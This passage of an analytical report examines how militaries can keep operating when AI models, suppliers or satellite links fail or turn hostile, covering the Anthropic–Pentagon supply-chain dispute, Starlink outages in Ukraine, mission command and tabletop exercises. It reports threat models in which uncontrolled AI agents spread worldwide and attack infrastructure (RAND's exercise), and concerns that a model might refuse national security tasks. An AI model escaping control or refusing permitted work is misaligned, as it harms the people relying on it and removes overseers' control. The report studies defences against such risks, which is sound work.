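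The disconnection rule helps explain why the responses differed. In 2015 officials were sure of the intrusion, and the Joint Staff could still use its classified networks, so officials could accept a full shutdown. In 2008 they were just as sure, but a shutdown would have disrupted two wars. Both times the military limited further damage fairly quickly and then needed weeks or months to recover. It also chose when to act, in peacetime offices in 2015 and against a spying operation in 2008. An attacker who struck during a battle would not give it that much time to recover.

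### Whether a supplier can alter or withdraw a model

A commander who relies on a commercial model also depends on the company that trained it. In 2026 this dependence became the subject of two lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing among other things that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In March Defense Secretary Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might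 compromise its systems.

The Pentagon feared losing Claude in the middle of a fight. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in March that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. A crew under attack would hardly have time for such a call.

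The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more broadly that a supplier who can withhold or change a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. This is reasonable up to a point, because an officer who loses a system in battle is no better off if the supplier meant no harm.

Anthropic replied that it had no such switch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. The model stays the same after Anthropic delivers it, and the company cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or turn it off. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for operations. The ban on autonomous warfare was a contract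 term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

The government then dropped the claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model and argued instead that the company might secretly change one before deployment. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government had later discussed using the company's newer Mythos model.

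On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under a separate supply chain law, upholding the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks. He noted that Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also relied on the company's role in training Claude, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals that Anthropic had since fixed.

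Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. A restriction the customer knows about is easier to plan around than a hidden one, because the department can choose another model for the task or keep people trained to do it.

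The evidence suggests that a remote shutdown of Claude Gov is unlikely. A refusal is more plausible, because training can make a model decline a request long after the supplier has lost access to it. The crew might mistake the refusal for a fault or a hijacking and disconnect a healthy system. Tests before deployment should catch common refusals, but they could miss one that only a rare wartime request would trigger.

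Changing suppliers only partly solves this. A company that accepts all lawful uses has less reason to train its model to refuse them. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and every supplier decides how its next version will behave. If the model ran on the supplier's own computers, the supplier could also stop the service.

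Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed similar rulings before. For now the California judgment stands, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

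### Seven months to remove Claude

The dispute also showed how quickly some civilian agencies could disconnect an AI model. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders told staff to block the tools with a firewall.

The Pentagon gave itself about six months and missed its deadline at the end of August. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was close to moving its classified work to other models. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September for intelligence work and to support operations against Iran. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić*,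 a Polish account of the BBC's report, says that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, where it helped analysts identify possible targets and write one-page reports for their superiors.

According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products soon after the September ruling, but did not explain the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who worked on the aircraft-identification experiments, told the BBC that such systems can be hard to remove once an organisation has built them into its work. A court order in March had also suspended some of the government's measures but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

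The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude while continuing to fight. If officers had discovered in March that an intruder controlled the model, administrators could probably have blocked the model within hours. But analysts would then have had to sort satellite images and drone footage with their remaining tools during the first weeks of a war with Iran.

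## Fighting on without trusted systems

A crew that disconnects a compromised system must still carry out its mission, such as escorting a tanker. Armed forces prepare for this in two main ways. Commanders explain the purpose of an operation in advance so that subordinates can continue without further orders, and signals staff arrange several separate ways to send messages. Since 2022, satellite network failures have strained both methods, mostly in Ukraine.

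### What a commander must explain beforehand

Mission command means telling subordinates the purpose of an operation and letting them choose how to achieve it. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to Prussia, where Helmuth von Moltke became chief of the general staff in 1857. Moltke believed that no plan could be relied on much beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, so he issued only the most essential orders and left the details to officers on the spot.

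The method depends on the commander's intent, a short paragraph that may cover the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that should exist at the end. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without the written order. If an order no longer fits the situation and a subordinate cannot reach the commander, Army doctrine requires the subordinate to act within the intent and report later, rather than wait for the radio to come back.

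The Army wrote these rules for soldiers, but an admiral could use the same format. An intent for the destroyer might read as follows:

- **Purpose:** keep oil moving through the strait without starting a war.
- **Key tasks:** stay close enough to the tanker to protect it, and keep both ships out of the coastal state's waters.
- **End state:** the tanker is in open sea, undamaged, by Friday evening.
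- **Decisions the admiral keeps:** any attack on a target ashore.
- **If the ship's data become doubtful:** navigate by radar and by eye, and ignore any change of route that arrives only through the battle management system.

The fourth item reflects the manual's instruction that commanders identify the decisions they will not delegate. The fifth is an addition to deal with a hostile AI. Without it, a captain would know what to do if the screens failed, but not if they kept working and might be showing false information.

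A clear statement of the commander's intent also helps a crew spot a forged order. An order to abandon the tanker and turn north would contradict that intent, so the crew would have reason to check it. This test is imperfect because admirals sometimes change their minds, and an intruder who has read the intent can forge an order that fits it.

The manual's best example of isolated soldiers succeeding comes from Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their landing zones. Small groups attacked whatever they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. The most exaggerated German reports gave their numbers as ten times the true figure.

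Those paratroopers knew the purpose of the landing and had trained to act on it. A modern unit may have had less practice at this. Shortly before the 2019 manual came out, the U.S. Army quoted Gen. Stephen Townsend, then head of its training and doctrine command, as saying many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". He saw a gap between what leaders preached and what they did. An officer whose superiors approve every small decision in peacetime will probably hesitate when the link to them fails.

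### Four ways to reach the admiral

Signals staff plan for lost contact with a list known as PACE, for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. Each name refers to a way of communicating, and users move down the list until one works. Ideally no two methods depend on the same equipment or supplier. This invented plan for the destroyer breaks that rule:

| Layer | Method | SpaceX's network fails | An intruder controls the ship's main network | All satellite links fail |
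|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service | Lost | Suspect | Lost |
| Alternate | Commercial Starlink terminal | Lost | Suspect | Lost |
| Contingency | Another supplier's military satellite link, connected through the ship's main network | Works | Suspect | Lost |
| Emergency | Stand-alone high-frequency radio with printed code tables | Works | Works | Works |

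The primary and alternate layers share a supplier and satellites. Some Starshield services use dedicated equipment but still send their data over the larger Starlink network, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). The contingency layer uses different satellites, but traffic on all three layers passes through the same software on board. An intruder in that software would leave the captain with one trustworthy radio.

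Suppose each of the plan's four layers has a 10% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If the top three always fail together and the fourth fails independently, the chance of losing all contact is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, which is a hundred times as high.

To improve the plan, the captain could make the alternate layer a direct radio link to a nearby ship, which would relay messages, and run the military satellite link from a separate computer. High-frequency radio can cover long distances without a satellite, but it carries little data, and an enemy can locate a ship by its transmissions.

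A plan also needs triggers for changing systems, because if the destroyer switches to high-frequency radio while the admiral's staff wait on Starshield, neither will hear the other. Both ends might agree to move down a layer after ten minutes without a reply, or as soon as a message fails an authentication check. Messages must also get shorter. CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023), guidance from the American civilian cybersecurity agency, points out that each step down usually means more manual work. At the contingency level, a sender may have to write a message by hand and give it to someone else to transmit.

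Shared dependencies are easy to miss. A Ukrainian drone officer told Politico in October 2026 that limits on Starlink had also stopped attacks by drones linked in a mesh, a network in which each aircraft passes signals to others. Antena 3's *Ucrainenii spun că oprirea sau restricționarea Starlink echivalează cu „un atac nuclear”*, which reports on the interview, explains that one drone with a Starlink terminal connected the whole group to its operators. MITRE's *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (2026) similarly warns civilian emergency managers that the connections that make commercial networks reliable on ordinary days become a weakness in a cyberattack that spreads across systems.

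### The attack on Viasat, February 2022

Early on 24 February 2022, as Russian troops entered Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Two Viasat officials told Air Force Magazine that the hackers had exploited the system that manages customers' terminals. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

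The attack permanently damaged tens of thousands of terminals, and many were still offline more than two weeks later, according to Stanford FSI's *Russo-Ukrainian War Highlights Cyber Threats to Satellite Communications*. Restarting a damaged terminal would not fix it, so a unit that relied on one needed another way to communicate.

Some of the users were in the Ukrainian military, but accounts differ on how much the attack hurt them. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a "really huge loss in communications". Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* later reported an official's view that the hack had not greatly affected the ability to coordinate operations. Both could be true if units lost many terminals but had other channels. A government at war also has reason to play down the damage, and neither statement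 included a count of the units that lost contact.

### Two Starlink outages in 2025

Ukraine's forces came to depend on Starlink soon after the invasion. Robert Brovdi, who commands the country's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. on 24 July 2025 that the service was down along the entire front (Polskie Radio, *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours*, 2025). No enemy caused the outage, which a Starlink vice president blamed on a failure of the software that runs the core network (Protz, *Starlink back online overnight*, 2025).

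Drone units delayed some missions and flew others without video. They also used strike drones for reconnaissance, Brovdi wrote in a post quoted by Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025). He did not say how many missions failed. Units coped for two and a half hours, but Russia had no warning of the outage and so had little chance to prepare an attack. Russian troops were also using smuggled Starlink terminals by then and probably lost their own connections. An enemy who caused such an outage could have an assault ready.

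The next month, another global Starlink outage left two dozen American unmanned boats drifting off California for almost an hour during a Navy test. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Military Times and based partly on internal Navy documents, found that this was one of several such disruptions. The boats were meant for a possible conflict with China. A large network of satellites is hard for an enemy to destroy, but its size is little help if one software fault can disable the whole network.

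### Russia loses Starlink, February 2026

On 5 February 2026, SpaceX cut off unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine at the Ukrainian government's request. Russian troops had relied on them for almost all their coordination at the front, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) reported an intercepted conversation in which a Russian soldier said his side had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left.

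A Ukrainian drone operator told The Star (2026) that he thought the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack. Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's substitutes for Starlink had failed (RBC-Ukraine, *Russian forces’ Starlink alternative fails*, 2026). Between 11 and 15 February, Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres.

The cut-off may not explain the whole advance, because Telegram, a messaging app that Russian soldiers also used, was blocked at the same time. ISW (2026), the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, judged that the Ukrainian counterattacks were probably taking advantage of the blocks on both Starlink and Telegram. The front also did not give way everywhere. On 10 February OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, described Russian gains in Kostiantynivka and around Kupiansk, while noting the damage to communications.

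Russia's method of attack may explain part of this. *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* argues that Russia's small, scattered assaults need little coordination by internet, whereas Ukraine depends on such coordination to keep its soldiers alive. Troops with crude tasks can carry on without a network, though a great many of them die. This is a poor model for mission command, which relies on subordinates who can judge when to change the plan.

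### Ukraine's speed limit, October 2026

On the night of 13–14 October, Ukraine's military Starshield terminals began losing their connections when they moved too fast, without warning from SpaceX. The reported cutoff speed ranged from 72 to 161 km/h across units and aircraft, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). A Ukrainian drone specialist told the outlet that he could not rule out a software fault, so even an expert could not at first tell a deliberate restriction from a breakdown.

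Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that SpaceX had introduced speed limits early in the year to stop Russian drones from using Starlink. Special military accounts exempted Ukrainian terminals. The limits therefore also gave someone outside Ukraine a way to restrict Ukrainian drones. Sources told Reuters that the order to do so came from the White House. Elon Musk, who owns SpaceX, later said he had closed a "loophole" in the commercial service. Accounts differ on whether he took responsibility for the military limits.

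Ukraine's defence ministry polled its units and set up backup channels, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026). The results varied greatly by task:

- Interceptor drones stopped about 74% of Russia's jet-powered drones during the restrictions, down from 77%. Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026) took these figures from ISW. The drop looks small, but it means that 26 of every 100 got through instead of 23, an increase of about an eighth. Other changes in the fighting could account for some of it.
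- Medium-range strikes suffered more. Military sources told ISW that units were losing more drones and cancelling some missions, as UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder* (2026) reported. The officer who spoke to Politico described a complete halt, but he was speaking at the start of the disruption.
- A battalion of drone operators told Militarnyi that the situation was complex but under control.

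Service returned to normal on 24 October, but the limits came back in November. TechRadar's *No Starlink, no problem* describes reports that Ukraine was relaying signals between drones and using European satellites, which carry less data. Neither Ukraine nor the equipment's maker has confirmed the satellite link. HeadTopics' *Starshield-Drosselung* reports that Dmytro Rohoziuk, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, said his troops always think in terms of plans B, C and D but could not easily replace Starshield.

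Ukraine had four years of war to develop those plans, and stationary terminals kept working throughout. A force that lost every terminal in its first week of fighting would do worse. In these cases, units could also tell that their links had failed. If a hostile AI left the connection up and altered a few messages, units would have no obvious moment to switch to their backup plan.

### Steering and navigating by hand

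Military units can fall back on simpler equipment only if someone still knows how to use it. A crew without satellite navigation can find their ship's position using landmarks, radar, or sextant sightings of the sun and stars. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring midshipmen to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks.

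Crews can lose control of a ship even when nothing has broken. On 21 August 2017, near Singapore, sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain tried to transfer throttle control to another console. They transferred steering as well without realising it, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died in the collision. American safety investigators blamed poor Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge.

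The Navy then tested 164 junior officers in ship simulators. Examiners had no concerns about 27, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. These officers were new to the job, so many may never have learned the skills.

Research on airline pilots gives a better idea of which skills fade. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still fly by hand, though they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 pilots in 2016 and found that hand-flying also depended on recent practice.

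This suggests that a ship's crew may need to practice choosing a course more than steering. AI is also taking over those decisions, and an officer who has spent a year approving a computer's recommended courses may still steer well but not know which course to choose.

The evidence that training restores lost skills is weaker. Both pilot studies measured existing ability and neither tested retraining, so they support regular practice but do not show how quickly an out-of-practice crew recovers. The U.S. Army's *Beyond SATCOM* recommends that units simulate the loss of satellites and hold periods when they may use only radios. These exercises would at least expose gaps in skill before an enemy does, but the article does not present them as a proven remedy.

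### When isolated units work against each other

Officers who act on their own judgement may get in each other's way, or shoot at each other. In Sicily, two nights after the scattered paratroopers had confused the Germans, American transport planes brought in reinforcements. Allied gunners on ships and ashore mistook the planes for enemy bombers and shot down 23. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) blames failed radio and satellite links for a friendly-fire attack at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003.

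Under Army doctrine, subordinates must weigh the benefit of acting alone against the risk of disrupting the wider operation. Commanders should also keep tighter control over tasks that need close timing, such as an air assault, than over a pursuit. A sensible plan for lost contact would therefore cancel or postpone closely timed tasks and give each unit its own area, so that it is unlikely to meet friendly forces unexpectedly.

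Escalation is harder to prevent. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59, which had lost contact with Moscow, to the surface. By one crew member's account, the captain thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo before other officers calmed him down. Other accounts differ, but a captain who can't reach his superiors and seems to be under attack could easily assume that war had begun.

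Mission command could make this more likely in one respect. Under the Army manual, a subordinate who is unsure whether to seek guidance or seize a passing opportunity should act, provided the action fits the commander's intent. That is good advice in a declared war, when hesitation wastes chances, but dangerous in a tense strait where the enemy may be software and the nearest foreign warship may be equally confused. The main protection is that the admiral reserves certain decisions, so the captain may defend the ship but not attack the coast, however long the link is down. The drawback is that an enemy who cuts the link can also block any attack that needs the admiral's approval.

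### Weapons that keep going

Unlike a captain, a machine that loses contact cannot tell when its last task no longer serves the admiral's purpose. For example, if a ceasefire begins an hour after the link fails, an armed drone that searches for targets by itself will keep searching.

When the Navy's boats lost their links, they drifted, which protected bystanders but would have made them easy targets in a war. Ukraine's drones kept moving. *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian corps as saying that links dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of 110 to 120 km/h. In that time a drone travels about 300 to 670 metres, far enough to reach a different street or a friendly position.

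Outages also push armed forces towards more autonomy. If a supplier can switch off a drone's link, the obvious response is to build drones that can navigate and find targets on their own. Rohoziuk's interview mentioned reports of a new system for drones that fly without an internet connection. Each improvement of this kind makes a force less vulnerable to jamming, but also makes it harder for its commanders to call off an attack.

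The objection is therefore strong for weapons that choose their own targets and weaker for those that fly to a fixed point. The Pentagon's time limit on an attack helps, because a clock inside the weapon can enforce it without a communications link. If an intruder has altered the clock, the captain will have to treat the ship's own drone as an enemy aircraft and warn nearby ships over a radio isolated from the drone's network.

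## Deciding whom to hold responsible and whether to use force

A captain can shoot down a hijacked drone without knowing who hijacked it, but a government needs to know who or what carried out an attack if it wants to retaliate or stop the next one at its source. Working this out is called attribution, and it is especially hard when the attacker may be an AI acting on nobody's orders.

In tabletop exercises, participants playing senior American officials have favoured opposite policies depending on whom they suspected. International law allows a state to defend itself against a sufficiently serious attack, but it does not settle what the state may strike when the attacker is an AI that no government or person directs.

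### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest public rehearsal of this decision, a two-hour RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

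The exercise began with a cyber-physical attack, meaning an attack through computers that changes what physical machines do. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The targets included self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players still had to advise the president.

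The second turn took place a week later. The government had now established that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China, if terrorists were responsible. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China to help quickly lock down networks before the agents spread further.

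The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to share information about its infected networks. A wrong first step would also be hard to reverse. The table shows what three possible first steps might do in each case. The consequences of guessing wrong are inferences from the players' reasoning.

| First step | China is responsible | Terrorists are responsible | A rogue AI is responsible |
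|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise forces near Taiwan | May forestall a Chinese move | Alienates a useful partner | Starts a confrontation with a country whose help matters most |
| Ask China to help secure networks | May show the attacker where defences are weak | Helps build a coalition | May slow the AI's spread |
| Protect key systems and isolate suspect data centres | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Players called steps like those in the last row "no-regret" responses because they made sense whoever was to blame. Players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. However, players in every run doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, and they did not know how much their emergency measures would hurt the public.

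Uncertainty about the culprit was a reason to wait, but players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. A real rogue AI would probably create both kinds of uncertainty at once, and leaders might then use force based on a guess about who was responsible.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the chaos. Some suggested writing rules of engagement for this kind of threat.

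The exercise offers little evidence of how military officers in particular would behave. RAND's figures add up to 50 players: 33 analysts and 17 current or former officials. Several military officials took part, but most of the serving officials were civil servants. Each group had only 11 to 14 people, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. Note-takers recorded what players discussed, but nobody measured whether their choices would have worked. The script also supplied a correct attribution within a week, which a real government might not get.

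The exercise does show that experienced people see these options as incompatible, and why. Other exercises suggest a similar lack of preparation. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) exercise gave players ambiguous reports that an AI company had lost control of a system, then added signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". Governments may also have to consider criminals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises for senior German, Dutch and French officials in which criminals exploited a government-backed AI model to carry out cyberattacks.

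### The 2025 cyber war games

In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri tested how leaders would respond to a deadly cyberattack by a state. They ran three games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Experts from government, industry, universities and research institutes played cabinet members. At the end of each game, the organisers asked the players whether the United States was at war.

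| Suspected attacker | Attack | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackouts | A few, all indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago during a blockade of Taiwan | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

Uncertainty about who was responsible slowed the players most in the Russia game. One private security firm blamed the Russian government, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some players were willing to accuse Russia anyway, but others wanted to wait, partly because allies might not support force without proof. One said, "we are not sure who to impose costs against". In the Iran game, players called for military strikes at once.

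The games differed in more than attribution. Iran was also the weakest opponent and had caused the most deaths, so the results cannot show how much each factor mattered. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and propose another 30 to 40 games to separate the causes.

Six of the ten players in the Russia game also thought that the country was at war, even though the evidence was disputed. Doubt had delayed their response but had not stopped them from reaching a conclusion. If a rogue AI had caused the blackouts, they would have been at war with the wrong opponent.

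Leaders in a hurry may also have few options short of military force. The players with cyber expertise explained that a cyberattack on Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare. A president who wanted to act that day might be able to launch missiles but not a cyberattack.

Harding has since proposed a way to reduce hesitation. In *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Harding argued that the United States should announce that it will assume destructive intent behind any cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and should then respond accordingly, possibly with economic or military measures. Harding said that muted responses have taught adversaries that such attacks are worthwhile. This is a reasonable argument about states that can be deterred. But assuming destructive intent would not identify the attacker, and the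 United States could retaliate against a government that had nothing to do with a rogue AI's attack.

### Lawmakers play against an AI

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a wargame in which members of two House committees played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the agent, also called Red Kraken, which was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario opened in summer 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise that effectively cut off Taiwan.

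Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the AI tools that route cargo. To win a target, a side needed three more tokens on it than its opponent. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports, causing disruptions of about three to five days. It then added attacks on the software and services that connect shippers with ports. In the last move, it attacked the data in AI logistics software that the lawmakers had left undefended.

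In the war game described in Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, the lawmakers suspected China from the start but did not know whether it was applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. Players had to decide whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. A few days of confusion at the ports could matter a great deal while they decided. The corrupted data might be even harder to respond to, because an officer whose ammunition goes to the wrong port may take the mistake for a clerical error.

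The event was closed-door, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), so the public learned little about how the lawmakers made their choices. CSIS, which led the exercise, also cites it as a reason for Congress to fund more games like it. The game is therefore better evidence of how an AI opponent can adapt than of how American leaders would respond.

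Red Kraken also points to a problem for investigators, who often identify attackers by their habits. An AI that has learned from published accounts of Chinese operations might behave like a Chinese group without any connection to China.

Suppose investigators think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be behind an attack, and then find that it resembles the work of a known Chinese group. To use invented figures, if an attack by China would show this resemblance 80% of the time and one by a rogue AI only 5% of the time, the chance that China is responsible rises from 50% to 94%. If an attack by the AI would show it 40% of the time, the chance rises only to 67%, and a president who retaliated against China would have a one in three chance of hitting the wrong party.

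Evidence is stronger if an imitator would be unlikely to produce it, as with an intercepted order from a Chinese commander. AI companies may also be able to identify the attacker, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. RAND's players thought rapid attribution might require a partnership with AI companies, because they have most of the expertise.

### When a cyber-physical attack counts as an armed attack

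The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) reviews how governments apply these rules to cyber operations. Governments that have addressed the question look at an operation's consequences rather than the attacker's means. Killing people by opening a dam's gates with malware could therefore be treated the same as killing them with a bomb.

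Most governments that have taken a position also distinguish an armed attack from lesser uses of force. They follow the International Court of Justice, which ruled in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their "scale and effects", are armed attacks. The United States instead holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, a position Schmitt and Pakkam describe as an outlier.

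Governments have offered some examples of what might qualify:

- New Zealand cites disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling system, with serious damage and loss of life.
- Norway says a cyber operation that crashes an aircraft may qualify, depending on its scale and effects.
- Singapore includes a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure.
- France would include considerable economic damage, even without physical harm.

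The Netherlands cautions that governments disagree about attacks that cause no deaths or physical damage. By these standards, the attack in RAND's exercise would probably qualify if a state had carried it out, since it killed 26 people and struck water and power systems. The Hugging Face break-in would not qualify, and false satellite signals that push a warship slightly off course probably would not either, though that could change if the ship ran aground and sailors died.

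Several smaller attacks can together count as an armed attack if the same attacker, or attackers acting together, carried them out. Copies of one AI that share information and divide work might meet that description, but governments developed the rule with human attackers in mind.

It is less clear whether an accident can be an armed attack. The International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) interprets the court's test as depending on scale and effects rather than the attacker's intentions. The United States, however, lists intent among the factors that states should consider. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) examines the related question of whether a state breaks the ban on force when its AI does something nobody intended. In one of Buchan's examples, a state sends a drone to kill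 a terrorist, but the drone kills a civilian because its facial recognition fails.

Even if such an accident counted as an armed attack, the victim would not automatically have the right to respond with force. Force in self-defence must be necessary, meaning that nothing less would stop the attack. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) frames this as whether the victim has any reasonably available alternative. If the faulty drone has already crashed and its owner has grounded the rest, force is unnecessary because the attack is over.

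Self-defence must also be proportionate, which in law means using no more force than the defence requires. The response need not be the same type as the attack, so a state may answer a cyberattack with missiles if nothing milder would work. Players in the CSIS games struggled with the word "proportionate" and often used it to mean a response that would match the harm or send a suitable message.

Governments also disagree about using force before an attack begins. The Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts would allow force when an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. Australia agrees, but the African Union's members call the question controversial. Showing that a rogue AI was "clearly committed" to an attack would be particularly hard if nobody understood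 what it was trying to do.

### What a captain may do at once

Governments handle questions about the UN Charter, while a captain facing an approaching drone relies on unit self-defence, a commander's authority to protect the unit without asking permission. The American standing rules of engagement, whose latest public version dates from 2005, make this both a right and a duty. The authority covers responses to a hostile act, such as firing at the ship, and to demonstrated hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent force. The captain should give a warning if time allows and use no more force than necessary to defend the ship.

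Unit self-defence does not depend on knowing who is responsible for an attack. A drone about to hit the ship is a threat whether Iran launched it, an intruder hijacked it or its own software failed. The captain still has to judge its behaviour correctly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes misjudged the behaviour of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

The captain's right to defend the ship does not automatically include defending others nearby. Under the American rules, only the president or the defense secretary can authorise the defence of foreigners and their property. If the tanker in the earlier example sails under a foreign flag, the captain needs orders that explicitly cover it.

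| Situation | What the captain may do at once | What needs higher approval |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked American drone dives at the ship | Shoot it down | Nothing |
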